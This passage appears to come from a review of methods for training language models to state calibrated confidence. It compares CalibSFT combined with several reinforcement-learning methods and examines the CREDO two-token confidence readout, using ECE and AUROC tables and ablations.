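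In the raw data, 61% of targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many problems every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 349 responses for each of 100 target values. The model learned reasoning only from the correct responses and confidence from all of them.

They then applied five reinforcement-learning methods, with and without the CalibSFT stage. The methods were RLCR, DCPO, CoCA, ReDoubt (which trains confidence after ordinary RLVR) and C3RL (which uses whole numbers from 0 to 9). The tests covered eight math benchmarks and eight on other subjects. Each cell shows the result without CalibSFT first, then with it.

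| Method | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

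Every average improved, and accuracy rose by a little over one point on average. Repeating RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds gave similar results. However, CalibSFT needs far more computation because the researchers first sampled more than 1.8 million responses. Some of the gain could also come from the additional training.

By itself, the supervised stage brought ECE on math down to 0.142, about the same as RLCR alone, but lowered AUROC on other subjects from 0.657 to 0.612. It also made the model underconfident on easy problems. On GSM8K, where about 95% of answers were right, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. RLCR then reduced it to 0.028, while ReDoubt and CoCA reduced it only to about 0.18.

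It is also unclear how much the variety of confidence values matters. When the researchers skipped the balancing step, the fine-tuned model concentrated 92% of its responses on three values, but its AUROC was slightly higher than with balancing (0.817 against 0.799). A model can rank its answers well with only a few values if it uses the low ones for doubtful answers. Wang and colleagues argue that a wide range helps the later reinforcement learning, but this comparison doesn't test that claim because it covers only the stage before.

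### CREDO: reading the number from two tokens

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that writing confidence as a number in text is itself the problem. Sampling the number adds noise. If a model states 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its expected squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always stated the average, 0.7. Sampling also limits what the model can learn from a mistake, because the reward scores the chosen number but doesn't provide a gradient for moving it up or down.

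The method proposed in the paper, CREDO (short for "confidence readout"), adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, H for high confidence and L for low. After the answer and a written analysis of its uncertainty, the model reaches a slot for one of these tokens. The confidence is their relative probability:

$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}$$

If H has a probability of 0.72 and L has 0.24, the confidence $c$ is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75. CREDO trains $c$ directly with a squared error, using the same mixed target as DCPO, and trains the answer with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also gives more weight to responses whose outcome was far from the confidence, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success.

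The paper also tested how much information other methods lose through sampling. It replaced each model's written number with an average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows the results on math, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | ECE, written number | ECE, digit average | AUROC, written number | AUROC, digit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
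| Untrained | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.644 | 0.765 |
| GRPO | 0.199 | 0.192 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.163 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

The digit probabilities ranked answers better than the stated numbers did in every case, and the difference was largest for the models without a calibration reward. Some of the apparent failure of stated confidence therefore comes from detail lost in sampling a single number. The overall level of confidence hardly changed, so sampling doesn't explain the overconfidence.

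On math, CREDO reached an ECE of 0.103, an AUROC of 0.933 and an accuracy of 75.2%. On code, its ECE was 0.064 and its accuracy was 60.0%. It kept the lowest ECE when the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on the other. When they trained the two tokens only through the reward, ECE on math was 0.262, so the direct squared error seems to account for most of the improvement in calibration.

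The lead in accuracy is less certain, because the chosen settings had the highest accuracy in the paper's sensitivity tests, which seem to use the same benchmarks as the main results. Other settings scored between 69.6% and 74.9% on math. Calibration depended much less on the settings, as long as the squared error had some weight.

The researchers also trained a model with plain GRPO and added a separate output that predicts whether each answer is right. On math, this simpler design came close to CREDO, with an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO with the same seed. On code, CREDO had a larger advantage in ECE, with 0.052 against 0.125 for the simpler design.

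### Is a readout still verbal confidence?

CREDO's score is closer to P(True) than to a stated percentage, because the precise number exists only in the token probabilities. CREDO prompts the model to write H if its answer is more likely right than wrong, and L otherwise. This letter is a very coarse verbal judgment, since a reader would see the same H at a probability of 0.55 as at 0.99.

As with verbal confidence, the model writes about its uncertainty before it reaches the slot, and the score can depend on that text. On math, removing this analysis from the method lowered AUROC from 0.933 to 0.902 and accuracy from 75.3% to 70.9%, but barely changed ECE (0.094 to 0.096). The score's calibration therefore doesn't depend on the model writing about its uncertainty.

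Because CREDO's confidence score comes from the probabilities of two tokens, its lower ECE than RLCR's is evidence that a trained probability can be better calibrated than a sampled number, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to state better numbers. CREDO also requires access to those probabilities, while a user of RLCR or DCPO needs only the text. A developer could compute CREDO's score and display it as "75%", but the model itself would not have stated that confidence.
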